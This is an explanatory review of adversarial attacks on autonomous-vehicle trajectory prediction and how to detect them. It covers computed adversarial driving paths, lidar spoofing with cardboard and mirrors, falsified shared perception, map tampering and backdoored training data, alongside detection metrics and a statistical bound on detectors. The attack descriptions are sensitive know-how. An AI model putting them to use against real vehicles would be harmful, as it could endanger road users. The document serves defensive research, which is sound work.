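# Detecting adversarial attacks on trajectory prediction in autonomous driving

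## What does a driving prediction model do, and how can its input be manipulated?

Trajectory prediction is the part of automated driving that forecasts where other road users will go. A self-driving car needs these forecasts because braking and steering take time, and if it responds only to where nearby vehicles are now, it will respond too late when one cuts in. A trajectory prediction model, usually a deep neural network, takes the recent positions of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, sometimes with a map, and outputs their likely positions over the next few seconds.

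Like other neural networks, these models are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the output badly wrong. Here the input is a history of motion. An *adversarial trajectory* may differ from ordinary driving by half a metre or less and still produce a forecast that ends in the wrong lane. Many researchers have shown that such attacks work, but far fewer have built a detector, a program that flags incoming motion that looks like an attack.

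### From sensors to steering

Engineers have traditionally built self-driving software as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) supply raw measurements. A perception module turns these into boxes, one for each object, with a position, size and heading. A tracker links the boxes over time, so that a box at 10 metres and a box at 11 metres a tenth of a second later become one car with a speed. The prediction model extends these tracks into the future. A planner then picks a path for the self-driving car that avoids the forecast paths, and a control layer, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes, converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

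Each module works from the output of the one before it, so an early error can affect every later module. In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced how these errors spread and found that prediction can amplify them. Their example is a phantom vehicle that an attacker creates with false laser returns. Placing a convincing phantom within five metres of a modern lidar is difficult, and a phantom farther away gives the car no reason to brake hard. But if the distant phantom appears to move, the prediction model can extend its track into the car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

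End-to-end driving models learn to turn sensor data into a driving plan as one system. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes such models at Wayve and Tesla. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these models still compute objects, maps and forecasts along the way. But training shapes these intermediate results to serve the final plan, so an attack detector may have no clean list of positions to read.

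Waymo's robotaxis use an in-between design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one trained model that fuses the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. The model also outputs explicit objects and road elements that engineers can check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that a separate onboard layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This layer guards against bad plans, but it is less clear that it would help against a bad forecast, since braking for a car that seems to be cutting in is lawful, physically possible and, given the forecast, sensible.

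### The forecasting task and its errors

At each time step, or frame, t, the model receives the last L_I states of every tracked object, covering frames t − L_I + 1 to t. A state always includes the object's position and may also include its speed, acceleration and heading. The model then predicts L_O future positions, for frames t + 1 to t + L_O. At the next frame, the input window moves forward by one frame and the model predicts again.

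L_I and L_O vary between datasets. *CVPR 2019 WAD Challenge on Trajectory Prediction and 3D Perception* (Zhang, Ma and Yang, 2020) describes a competition on ApolloScape, a dataset that Baidu recorded in urban rush-hour traffic. The competition uses two labelled frames per second, with three seconds of history and three seconds of forecast, so L_I and L_O are both 6. Researchers commonly use NGSIM, a set of American highway recordings, with 15 frames in and 25 out at 5 frames a second. Waymo's public dataset, which appears in the comparison in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), has a forecast horizon of eight seconds at 10 frames a second.

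The frame rate matters for detection. Six positions yield five velocities and only four accelerations, which is very little data for judging whether someone is driving strangely.

Two measures of error are standard. Write p(k) for the predicted position at frame k and s(k) for the true one. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between them over the forecast:

ADE = (1 / L_O) × Σ ‖p(k) − s(k)‖, summed over k = t + 1, …, t + L_O

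The final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last frame alone, ‖p(t + L_O) − s(t + L_O)‖.

Neither measure contains a direction, and for safety the direction can be what counts. A forecast that puts a neighbouring car two metres too far forward leaves it in its lane, whereas two metres to the side may put it in front of the self-driving car. Attack researchers therefore add a *directional deviation*. At each frame they take the error p(k) − s(k), keep only the part of it that points in a chosen direction (left, right, front or rear, relative to the true direction of travel), and average the result:

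D = (1 / L_O) × Σ (p(k) − s(k)) · r(k), where r(k) is an arrow of length one in the chosen direction

Suppose a car drives straight on while the forecast drifts a further half metre to the left in each of six frames, so that the error grows from 0.5 to 3.0 metres. The average displacement error (ADE) is 1.75 metres and the final displacement error (FDE) is 3.0 metres. The average deviation is also 1.75 metres to the left, which is −1.75 metres to the right, and it is zero to the front and rear. If the same six errors pointed forward, ADE and FDE would not change, although the danger would be quite different.

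### The 2022 attack

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented their attack as the first on trajectory prediction for self-driving cars to consider real-world constraints and impacts. The attacker drives an ordinary car near the self-driving one and follows a path computed in advance.

An attacker finds that path by constrained optimisation, starting with a normal trajectory and searching for small shifts in its positions that make the forecast as wrong as possible, measured by ADE, FDE or deviation in one chosen direction. Limits called *stealth constraints* keep the result drivable and ordinary-looking. Speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes must all stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average, and no position may move by more than one metre. One metre is the space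 on either side of a car about 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a lane about 3.7 metres wide.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three prediction models (FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++) and three datasets (ApolloScape, NGSIM and nuScenes), using 100 scenes from each dataset. On average, ADE rose by 167% and FDE by 150%. In 62.2% of attacks, the deviation averaged over the whole forecast exceeded 1.85 metres, half the width of a lane. If the error grows steadily over six frames, an average of 1.85 metres means that the last predicted point is about 3.2 metres off, and a sideways error of that size puts the point in the next lane.

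The averages cover very different cases. Trajectron++'s ADE on ApolloScape rose more than fivefold, from 1.31 to 7.11 metres. GRIP++'s ADE on the NGSIM highway data rose by only about a quarter, from 7.29 to 9.24 metres, because its forecasts were already poor without an attack. The percentage increase therefore depends as much on the model's normal accuracy as on the attack. Better normal accuracy also doesn't guarantee better accuracy under attack. Trajectron++ had the best normal forecasts on ApolloScape, but FQA had a smaller error under attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to FQA's heavy reliance on the last two positions, which leaves an attacker little to gain from changing the earlier ones.

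More important for a detector, the headline figures describe an attack on a single forecast. A car in traffic makes a new forecast at every frame, and one bad forecast among many good ones may do little harm. When the attack on ApolloScape had to spoil every forecast for three seconds, ADE still rose by 142%, but the share of deviations above 1.85 metres fell to 22%, from 53.6% for the single-forecast attack on the same data. Sustained attacks are harder because the same few shifted positions have to spoil several forecasts at once. Small shifts can still cause large errors. When the single-forecast attack was limited to shifts of 0.2 metres instead of one metre, ADE rose by 86%, and 27% of deviations passed the half-lane mark.

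A wrong forecast can make a self-driving car brake hard. In one scene, another car drives alongside the self-driving car in the neighbouring lane, and GRIP++ forecasts its path with a sideways deviation of only 0.18 metres. The attacker then shifts the other car's positions by at most half a metre over three seconds, and the deviation towards the self-driving car's lane grows to 1.27 metres. That average is less than half a lane, but for the first few frames the predicted path crosses the self-driving car's own, so the other car seems to be changing lanes. Based on the open-source planning code of Baidu's Apollo driving software, Zhang and colleagues calculated that the self-driving car would brake at 12 m/s², which exceeds the software's limit for normal driving and could well cause a rear-end collision.

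That figure is a calculation on a recorded scene. In a separate test, they ran the complete Baidu Apollo 6.0 software, which has its own prediction model, in the LGSVL driving simulator. An adversarial trajectory also made that model falsely predict a lane change, and the simulated car braked.

The opposite error, missing a real lane change, may be worse because it leaves the self-driving car less time to stop, whereas predicting a false one causes a needless stop. In another recorded scene, the attacker's car was moving into the self-driving car's lane, but the adversarial version of its path made the model keep predicting that it would go straight. The model predicted the lane change 2.5 seconds later than it otherwise would have.

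The evidence comes from recorded traffic, in which the surrounding cars cannot react, and from a simulator. Nobody drove these trajectories on a road, and the models date from 2019 and 2020. Later attacks include *DTP-Attack* (2026), which needs no access to the model's internals. The 2022 results are best read as proof that the weakness exists, and as a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed against a car in service today.

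### Real motion and false data

Later researchers doubted that anyone would carry out the attack in this form. Zheng, Ying and colleagues objected in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* that it also endangers the attacker. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* that a real vehicle can't easily follow a computed path exactly, and that the path works only if the victim travels at the expected speed. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that software could do the driving. They had also found that the attack kept about 95% of its effect when the attacker had to guess how the surrounding traffic would move. This answers part of the objection, but it does not show that a real car can follow the path closely enough.

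Lou and colleagues parked the attacker's car at the roadside and placed pieces of cardboard around it. The extra laser reflections shifted the box that the victim car's perception software drew around the parked car. These shifts accumulated into a track, and the prediction model forecast that the parked car was pulling out. Randomly placed cardboard produced a harmless false path that pointed away from the victim, but cardboard in computed positions produced one that crossed the victim's path and made a real test car brake suddenly. On the nuScenes dataset, the collision rate reached 63%. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that flat mirrors can also cause lidar errors, making phantom obstacles appear and real ones vanish, and that the open-source driving software Autoware responded with hazardous manoeuvres.

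Attackers can also manipulate the input through collaborative perception, in which vehicles share sensor data by radio to cover each other's blind spots. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) assumes that one participant sends false data that shift the perceived position of a real nearby car by no more than half a metre in any frame. The tracker and prediction model turn these small shifts into average trajectory deviations of up to 10 metres. In simulations where the victim's reactions fed back into the traffic scene, shifting the perceived car towards the victim's lane caused needless braking in 75% of scenarios.

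An attacker can also falsify the map without altering the moving objects. Zheng and colleagues assumed the attacker had access to the server from which a car downloads its maps, and found that small changes to the maps raised prediction errors on nuScenes by 29 to 110%. Someone who can tamper with the training data can also teach the model to respond wrongly to a particular manoeuvre, as *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) showed.

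For detection, the most useful distinction among these attacks is where the falsehood lies. In the false lane change example, a *driven attack* means that the attacker's car really moves half a metre within its lane. Lidar, camera and radar all measure the movement correctly, and so would a second self-driving car or a camera on a lamp post. In a *data manipulation attack*, the other car holds its line or stands still, and the data falsely show it moving. An independent measurement could, at least in principle, contradict the false one. A falsified map can likewise fail to match the road. Poisoned training data are harder to classify because the attacker may later drive the triggering manoeuvre for real, but the training set or the resulting model still contains something false to find.

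A driven attack produces no such contradiction, because the sensors measure the attacker's real motion and only the forecast is wrong. The car cannot check the forecast until the predicted time comes, and better sensors would only measure the same motion more precisely. A detector therefore has to decide whether a real movement is suspicious, and drivers who are tired, distracted or looking for a parking space also move oddly. Zhang and colleagues observed that adversarial trajectories tend to change speed or acceleration often, but that a small fraction of normal trajectories do the same and look no different. The two groups differ in the driver's intention, which no sensor measures.

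### Scoring a detector

Some normal driving looks like an attack, so a detector will make mistakes. Its quality depends on which mistakes it makes and how many. Most detectors compute a score for each input, such as how unsteadily a car accelerates, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. The table shows invented results for 1,000 trajectories at one threshold.

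| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, 80 out of 125, or 64%.

TPR and FPR each use a single row of the table, so they do not depend on how common attacks are. Precision combines counts from both rows, so it falls as attacks become rarer. With 9,000 normal trajectories instead of 900, the same detector still has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, but false alarms rise to 450 and precision drops to 15%. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that readers easily miss this when a paper reports only TPR and FPR.

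To compare detectors without choosing a single threshold, researchers try every threshold and plot the results. Plotting TPR against FPR gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5, however rare attacks are. The AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The area under the curve of precision against TPR is the AUPR. A perfect detector also scores 1 on this measure, but random guessing scores the share of attacks in the data, which is 0.1 in the table and would be 0.001 if one trajectory in a thousand were an attack. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives that share.

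*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUPR is not necessarily a better measure than AUROC for rare events. AUROC counts false alarms equally at every threshold, while AUPR gives most weight to false alarms among the highest scores, where the detector flags few inputs. The right weighting depends on whether a false alarm or a missed attack does more harm, which rarity alone does not determine. A car runs its detector at one threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different true positive rates at the false positive rate a passenger would tolerate. An engineer needs to know that true positive rate, so reporting only AUROC or AUPR is not enough.

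## What do researchers mean when they call an attack stealthy?

Researchers call an attack on trajectory prediction stealthy, natural or realistic on the grounds that the altered trajectory stays within certain limits or looks ordinary by some measure. They seldom report how often a detector would catch the attack. The limits have changed a good deal since 2022, because later researchers kept finding fault with the driving that earlier attacks produced.

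### Limits on position and motion

Zhang and colleagues' 2022 attack set limits of one metre for displacement and three standard deviations for speed and acceleration. When a set of shifts broke these limits, they multiplied all the shifts by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that brought the trajectory back inside. They also checked three recorded positions on either side of the altered stretch, so that the join would look natural. They argued that AVs could not easily classify such trajectories as anomalies.

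We can tell little about how a path looks from a limit on displacement alone. Suppose a car drives straight at a steady speed, and an attacker shifts its positions alternately 0.2 metres left and 0.2 metres right. At two frames a second, the sideways acceleration computed from three successive positions is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 0.5² = 3.2 m/s², a brisk swerve. At ten frames a second, the same shifts give 80 m/s², more than any car can achieve.

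The limit on acceleration should exclude such paths, but its value comes from the dataset. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) notes that the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach. Accelerations estimated from positions recorded twice a second are unreliable, so a limit derived from them allows impossible driving.

### A path that a car can drive

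Cao and colleagues therefore altered the car's controls instead of its positions. They used the kinematic bicycle model, a standard simplified description of how a vehicle moves. At each step the car has a speed v and a heading θ, and the driver chooses an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. Over a short time Δt:

v(t + 1) = v(t) + a(t) × Δt

θ(t + 1) = θ(t) + v(t) × κ(t) × Δt

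The car moves a distance v(t) × Δt in the direction θ(t). These equations are differentiable, so an optimiser can calculate how a little more braking or steering at one moment would change the forecast error several frames later.

The attacker first finds controls that reproduce the recorded path at a much finer time resolution. An optimiser then adjusts those controls to make the forecast worse, with penalties for coming close to other road users, straying more than a metre from the original path or exceeding what a vehicle can do.

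Cao and colleagues tested this on 150 nuScenes scenes. Between 9 and 14% of the 2022 attack's trajectories broke the physical limit on curvature, while none of theirs did, because their method enforces the limit. In a more informative test, they reran the 2022 attack with correct physical limits. Without an attack, the ADE of AgentFormer, a prediction model that also used a map here, was 1.83 metres. The original 2022 attack raised it to 2.34 metres, but the corrected version raised it to only 1.88, so most of the added error had depended on physically impossible driving. Cao and colleagues' own attack raised the ADE to 3.39 metres within physical limits, which shows that the model was just as vulnerable to drivable paths and that the older search had been poor at finding them.

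A drivable path can still be strange, so they also looked at behaviour. One measure was how strongly the attacking car's path would affect the plans of vehicles within five metres. The 2022 attack changed this influence by 2.33 on their scale, and two versions of their own attack changed it by 1.12 and 1.34. They also showed 50 attack trajectories on a map to five licensed drivers, who judged that an average of 2.2 trajectories, or 4.4%, broke traffic rules. This is a weak test of stealth, because a car that weaves within its lane breaks no rule but may still be easy to pick out from the cars around it.

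*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (2023) uses a looser standard, in which inputs look natural if, for example, they stay close to the original inputs and away from obstacles.

### Smoothness and the motion that follows

Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *SA-Attack* that fixed limits cannot suit both slow and fast traffic. They also found that AdvDO's altered path drifts from the original, so it doesn't join smoothly with the car's later motion. Cao and colleagues had tested a version of AdvDO that held the car's current state fixed, but it raised AgentFormer's ADE to only 2.23 metres, compared with 3.39 without that constraint. Part of the attack's strength evidently came from altering the car's current state.

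SA-Attack first searches for the path shape that most disturbs the forecast, subject only to the one-metre limit, so the shape need not be drivable. A simulated driver then follows it by *pure pursuit*, a method of steering towards a point some distance ahead on the path. The distance grows with speed, so a fast car turns more gently than a slow one. The curvature of the simulated car's path changes at a limited rate, as it would with a real steering wheel. Its path starts from a recorded state and aims for the first recorded position after the altered stretch, which smooths the join.

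SA-Attack raised ADE by 120% on average, and its accelerations stayed within 1.8 m/s² in every scene. About 10% of the 2022 attack's trajectories exceeded 6 m/s², which Yin and colleagues give as the usual maximum for an ordinary car. They concluded that a car could easily recognise those trajectories as anomalous, but they ran no detector on either attack. SA-Attack would plausibly be better at evading a detector that looks for harsh acceleration. However, it is easy to be smoother than the 2022 attack, and the comparison doesn't show how SA-Attack's accelerations compare with those of normal drivers in the same scenes.

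*Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024) similarly argues that earlier attacks differ so much from human driving that anomaly detectors can easily identify them. It reports a success rate of over 87% for an attack meant to be stealthier.

Most attack papers also measure errors in a flawed way. They alter a car's past motion and then compare the forecast with the future that followed the original motion. But if the altered motion leaves the car pointing left, the car may no longer be able to reach the original future, and a forecast that it will go left may be reasonable. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and uses an attack from 2025 that avoids it. This *future-state attack* alters the car's past and future controls together, so that the past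 and future motion form one drivable path, and keeps both parts close to the original manoeuvre.

The attack can change acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. To limit displacement, it adds a penalty of −ln(d_max − d), where d is the distance from the original path and d_max is the largest distance allowed. The penalty grows without limit as d approaches d_max, so an optimiser that takes small enough steps keeps d below d_max.

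The original tests ran Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns that people had driven in a simulator. The results show how much an attack's strength can depend on unrealistic motion. Without an attack, the ADE was 0.12 metres and the cars' average acceleration, ignoring its direction, was 0.5 m/s². The 2022 attack raised the ADE to 3.07 metres, but its trajectories needed an average acceleration of 49 m/s², about five times that of gravity. This is partly because the attack bases its limits on the recordings, which include simulated collisions with extreme accelerations. Altering the controls and constraining only the past gave an ADE of 1.03 metres and an average acceleration of 1.7 m/s². Constraining the future as well reduced these to 0.25 metres and 0.9 m/s². Even then, the average acceleration was about 77% higher than in normal driving, a difference that a detector might be able to use.

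This attack can also cause large errors. When Schumann and colleagues tested it on recordings of German roundabouts, with the displacement limited to 0.25 metres, Trajectron++'s ADE rose from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Under the same limit, the ADE of another model, ADAPT, rose only from 0.54 to 0.66 metres. The researchers describe the attack as "not easily detectable by simple filters", but they did not test a filter on it.

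### Closeness to the original path

*DTP-Attack* drops the fixed limits during the search and instead tries to bring the altered trajectory close to the original. The attacker first decides what counts as a wrong forecast, for instance one that deviates by an average of more than two metres to the left. The search begins with a random altered trajectory that causes such a forecast, even if the trajectory looks odd. It then alternates between sideways steps, which change the trajectory's shape while keeping it about equally far from the original, and forward steps, which move it closer. The search keeps a step only if the forecast is still wrong, and otherwise tries a smaller one. In one example, the distance from the original fell from 9.48 metres to 1.20 metres after 24 queries to the model and to 0.29 metres after 2,007.

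The reasoning is that a trajectory very close to a real one will be realistic even without explicit physical limits. The experiments still counted an attack as successful only if it also satisfied the vehicle model from SA-Attack.

*DTP-Attack* describes its changes as barely perceptible and less likely to be detected, but its experiments include no detector, and it names detection as future work. Between 41 and 81% of its attacks made a car appear to be about to turn, speed up or slow down, with the lowest rate for Trajectron++ with a map. The reported perturbations of 0.12 to 0.45 metres come from a separate experiment, which aimed to raise the overall prediction error. The paper labels these figures as mean squared errors but gives them in metres. If they are averages of squared distances, 0.45 corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.67 metres.

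| Attack | What was limited | What was measured | Detector run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Displacement (1 m); speed, acceleration and its rate of change (three standard deviations) | Forecast error at different displacement limits; detection rates | Yes: 88% TPR, 27% FPR |
| Cao and colleagues, 2022 | Acceleration and curvature, through a vehicle model; displacement (about 1 m) | Broken curvature limits; influence on nearby vehicles; opinions of five drivers | No |
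| Yin and colleagues, 2024 | Displacement during the search (1 m); rate of change of curvature; return to the recorded path | Maximum acceleration | No |
| Future-state attack, 2025 | Changes in acceleration and curvature; distance from the original past and future path | Displacement, average acceleration and curvature | No |
| *DTP-Attack*, 2026 | Distance from the original path, made as small as possible; a vehicle model as a final check | Average size of the shifts; success rate | No |

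### Passing a check and escaping detection

Only one attack in the table was tested against a detector. The detector, which measures how unsteadily a car accelerates, caught 88% of the attacked trajectories but also flagged 27% of normal ones.

This does not contradict the claim that the attacks met their stealth constraints. A stealth result shows that some attack passes one particular check, and a different detector may still catch that attack. To be useful, a detector must flag nearly all attacks of a stated class, such as all driven attacks with shifts of up to one metre, and almost no normal driving.

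An attack that stays within the limit of three standard deviations can still be detectable. Suppose that acceleration in normal driving follows a bell curve, and that an attack always produces accelerations exactly 2.5 standard deviations from the average. These all pass the check, but normal accelerations lie at least that far out only about 1.2% of the time, so a detector with its threshold at 2.5 would catch every attack at a false positive rate of about 1.2%. The detector can use how often normal driving produces a value, whereas the stealth constraint only checks whether normal driving ever produces it.

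Defining stealth as closeness to the original path has another weakness, because the car under attack cannot measure that closeness. In a driven attack, the original path is the one the attacker's car would otherwise have taken. The car under attack observes only the altered path and has to judge whether normal drivers move that way. A path 0.2 metres from the original may still zigzag in a way that no driver does. An ordinary lane change should raise no suspicion, even though it ends more than three metres from where the car would otherwise have been.

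### A limit on every detector

Detection therefore depends on how much the distributions of normal and attacked inputs overlap. Statisticians measure this with the *total variation distance*. Let P be the probability distribution of normal inputs and Q that of attacked inputs. For any set B of possible inputs, P(B) is the probability that a normal input falls in B, and Q(B) is the probability that an attacked input does. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between Q(B) and P(B) over all sets B. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

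Every detector with a fixed threshold divides the possible inputs into those that raise an alarm and those that do not. Call the first set A. The false positive rate is then P(A) and the true positive rate is Q(A), so:

TPR − FPR = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

TPR ≤ FPR + TV(P, Q)

The inequality holds because TV is the largest difference in probability over a collection of sets that includes A. It applies to both a simple threshold and the largest neural network.

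To illustrate the bound with imagined numbers, suppose a detector classifies trajectories only as calm, uneven or rough. Normal trajectories are 70% calm, 20% uneven and 10% rough, while attacked ones are 10% calm, 30% uneven and 60% rough. Uneven and rough trajectories are more common under attack, by 10 and 50 percentage points, so the total variation distance is 0.6. A detector that flags both kinds reaches the bound, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. If that FPR is too high, the detector can flag only rough trajectories, which lowers the FPR to 10% but also lowers the TPR to 60%.

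Under this bound, a detector can catch 99% of attacks while flagging 0.1% of normal inputs only if the distance is at least 0.989, which means the two groups hardly overlap. If an attacker could bring the distance down to 0.1, no detector with an FPR of 1% could catch more than 11% of the attacks. That would be a strong stealth result because it would apply to every possible detector that receives the same inputs.

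The bound also means that any tested detector gives a minimum for the distance, equal to its TPR − FPR. Zhang and colleagues' detector had a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 27%, so the distance between normal driving and their attacks was at least 0.88 − 0.27 = 0.61. As a group, the attack trajectories were therefore statistically easy to tell from normal ones. Zhang and colleagues had described them as natural, which they may have been in the sense that a car could drive them.

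The figure of 0.61 is estimated from a small sample. If the two rates come from 100 normal and 100 attacked trajectories, one of each per test scene, and these are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.11. The researchers may also have chosen the detector's threshold after seeing how it performed on the same data, which would make the estimate somewhat too high. Neither problem is nearly large enough to reduce the distance to zero.

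The detector flagged more than a quarter of normal trajectories, which is too many for it to be usable, and a better detector may not exist. A single detector can establish only a minimum for the distance, in this case 0.61. If the true distance is close to that, no detector that sees the same trajectories could catch more than about 62% of these attacks at an FPR of 1%. But the true distance could also be 0.95, if the attacked trajectories differ from normal ones in ways that a measure of unsteady acceleration misses.

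An attack that defeats one detector has not been shown to be stealthy in general, because that detector may have used the wrong feature. To claim that an attack is hard to detect, researchers should at least train several different detectors on it and report each one's true positive rate at a low false positive rate. Even then, low true positive rates would be evidence about those detectors and would not prove that the distance between normal and attacked data is small.

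The distance also depends on which attacks go into Q. The figure of 0.61 applies to the 2022 attack on three-second trajectories from ApolloScape. It doesn't directly measure SA-Attack's smoother paths or the future-state attack's smaller ones, which may well be closer to normal driving. The 88% is an average over the attacks in the test, and an attacker who knows the detector can choose from the remaining 12% or search for more like them, which changes Q.

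The distance between the two distributions also depends on the detector's inputs. Extra inputs can increase the distance but never reduce it, because a detector can be built to ignore them. Adding the car's own lidar data could increase it greatly when a false track arrives through shared perception, but would add much less against a driven attack. A claim of stealth therefore has to specify the detector's inputs as well as the attack.

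### Attacks as a way to test a model

Researchers who build attacks can reasonably reply that evading detectors need not be the purpose. Zhang and colleagues wrote that their attack can be used to find "the worst but realistic cases of prediction". On this view, a trajectory is worth studying if a real car could drive it and the model's forecast is badly wrong. An engineer would want to correct that forecast whether or not a detector would flag the trajectory.

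There is some evidence that attacks are useful in this role, and that realistic ones are more useful. Cao and colleagues used adversarial training, which meant training AgentFormer on attacked trajectories. Training on their own, more realistic attack reduced the ADE under that attack from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, while training on the 2022 attack, with its partly impossible paths, reduced it only to 2.81 metres. Both made normal forecasts worse. The share that missed the true path rose from 28.2% to 35.1% after training on their own attack, and to 37.8% after training on the 2022 attack. In another experiment, they used the same vehicle model to generate extra training trajectories that were not attacks, and the ADE on normal data fell from 1.83 to 1.69 metres.

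None of these benefits requires an attack to escape detection. The reply is a weaker defense of papers that also present smoothness or small shifts as protection against being noticed, as Yin and colleagues and *DTP-Attack* both do. That claim is a prediction about detectors, so testing it requires running a detector.

The reply also doesn't establish how often such worst cases would occur without an attacker. A large distance between attacked and normal trajectories suggests that ordinary drivers rarely produce the attacked ones, so fixing the worst cases may hardly change a model's average error in daily traffic. But a fleet that covers millions of miles will encounter many rare manoeuvres, and a model that fails on an attacker's half-metre swerve may also fail when a driver swerves that far to avoid a pothole.

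## Can simple rules about motion expose an attack?

A rule about motion needs only the positions that the prediction model already receives, so it requires almost no extra computation. Zhang and colleagues built two such detectors alongside their 2022 attack. Both check for the frequent changes in acceleration typical of their adversarial trajectories.

### A threshold and a classifier

The rule-based detector computes a car's acceleration at each frame and then the variance of these accelerations over the trajectory. For n accelerations a(1), …, a(n) with mean m, the variance is:

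V = (1 / n) × Σ (a(i) − m)²

The detector raises an alarm if V, the variance of the car's acceleration, is above a threshold. V depends on how much the acceleration varies, not on how large it is, so a car that brakes steadily at 3 m/s² has a V of zero.

The other detector is a *support vector machine* (SVM), a classifier that learns from labelled examples. It treats each example as a point whose coordinates are its features, in this case the size and direction of the acceleration. Training finds the boundary between normal and abnormal points that leaves the widest gap on either side. Zhang and colleagues used a common version that allows curved boundaries. It gives a new trajectory x the score

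f(x) = b + Σ w(i) × exp(−γ ‖x − x(i)‖²)

where the x(i) are training examples, mostly ones near the boundary. The weights w(i) are positive for abnormal examples and negative for normal ones, and b and γ are constants. Each example counts for less the farther it lies from x, so x receives a positive score, and an alarm, if it resembles the abnormal examples more than the normal ones.

Zhang and colleagues fitted both detectors without using any attacks. They trained the SVM and chose thresholds using normal trajectories kept out of the attack experiments and abnormal ones made by shifting positions at random. They then tested the detectors on three-second trajectories from ApolloScape. Fitting to random shifts avoids tying the detector to one attack, but random shifts make a car's motion more erratic than an attack needs to. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker who can see inside the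 prediction model can use smaller shifts, because the attacker's search avoids some that don't help the attack.

The simple rule beat the SVM. At the threshold Zhang and colleagues chose, the rule had a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 27%, and it performed about equally well against attacks on all three prediction models. They concluded that the variance of acceleration is the key difference between adversarial and normal trajectories. The SVM may also have fitted features of the random shifts that real attacks lack.

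It is unclear why they chose that threshold. They write that they selected the threshold parameters for the best AUROC, but AUROC measures performance across all thresholds, so it cannot be used to choose one.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high false positive rate to normal trajectories that show the same pattern as attacks. In an invented example, a car drives at constant speed for six frames, half a second apart, and an attacker shifts its fourth position forward by 0.3 metres. The computed accelerations are 0, 1.2, −2.4 and 1.2 m/s², with a variance of 2.16. A driver who cruises and then brakes for a red light might produce 0, 0, −3 and −3 m/s², with a variance of 2.25. Any variance threshold low enough to flag the attack would also flag the braking driver.

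Braking at stop lines and turning at junctions are also hard to forecast. In ApolloScape scenes with an average acceleration above 1 m/s², the average displacement error (ADE) was 31% higher than in scenes with lower acceleration, even without an attack. False alarms would therefore probably be most common where the forecasts are already least reliable.

### How far a position can move

The acceleration at frame t comes from three successive positions:

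a(t) = (s(t + 1) − 2 s(t) + s(t − 1)) / Δt²

If an attacker moves one position, s(t), by a distance d, the acceleration at that frame changes by 2d/Δt² and the accelerations at the two neighbouring frames change by d/Δt² in the opposite direction. The difference between neighbouring accelerations therefore changes by up to 3d/Δt². Dividing by Δt shows that *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, changes by up to 3d/Δt³.

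At two frames a second, Δt is 0.5 seconds, so a shift of d metres can add as much as 8d m/s² to the acceleration and 24d m/s³ to the jerk. For a car at constant speed on ApolloScape, the limits in the 2022 attack are 9.9 m/s² for acceleration along the direction of travel and 16.8 m/s³ for jerk. The acceleration limit alone would allow a shift of 1.24 metres, but the jerk limit reduces this to 16.8/24, or about 0.70 metres. The nuScenes jerk limit is 3.9 m/s³, which allows a shift of only 0.16 metres.

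| Dataset | Frames per second | Largest single shift, lengthwise | Largest single shift, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApolloScape | 2 | 0.70 m | 0.13 m |
| nuScenes | 2 | 0.16 m | 0.04 m |
| NGSIM | 5 | 0.005 m | 0.002 m |

The jerk limit is the tighter of the two in every row. NGSIM allows shifts of only a few millimetres, partly because its highway traffic is calm and partly because its higher frame rate multiplies the effect of a shift. ApolloScape allows the largest shifts of the three datasets and is the only one on which Zhang and colleagues report results for their detectors. Its acceleration limit implies a standard deviation of roughly 3 m/s² in normal traffic, so an attack can change acceleration a great deal without exceeding the limit. The variance rule might separate attacks from normal driving better on the calmer datasets, though attackers who kept to the limits there would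 also make smaller changes.

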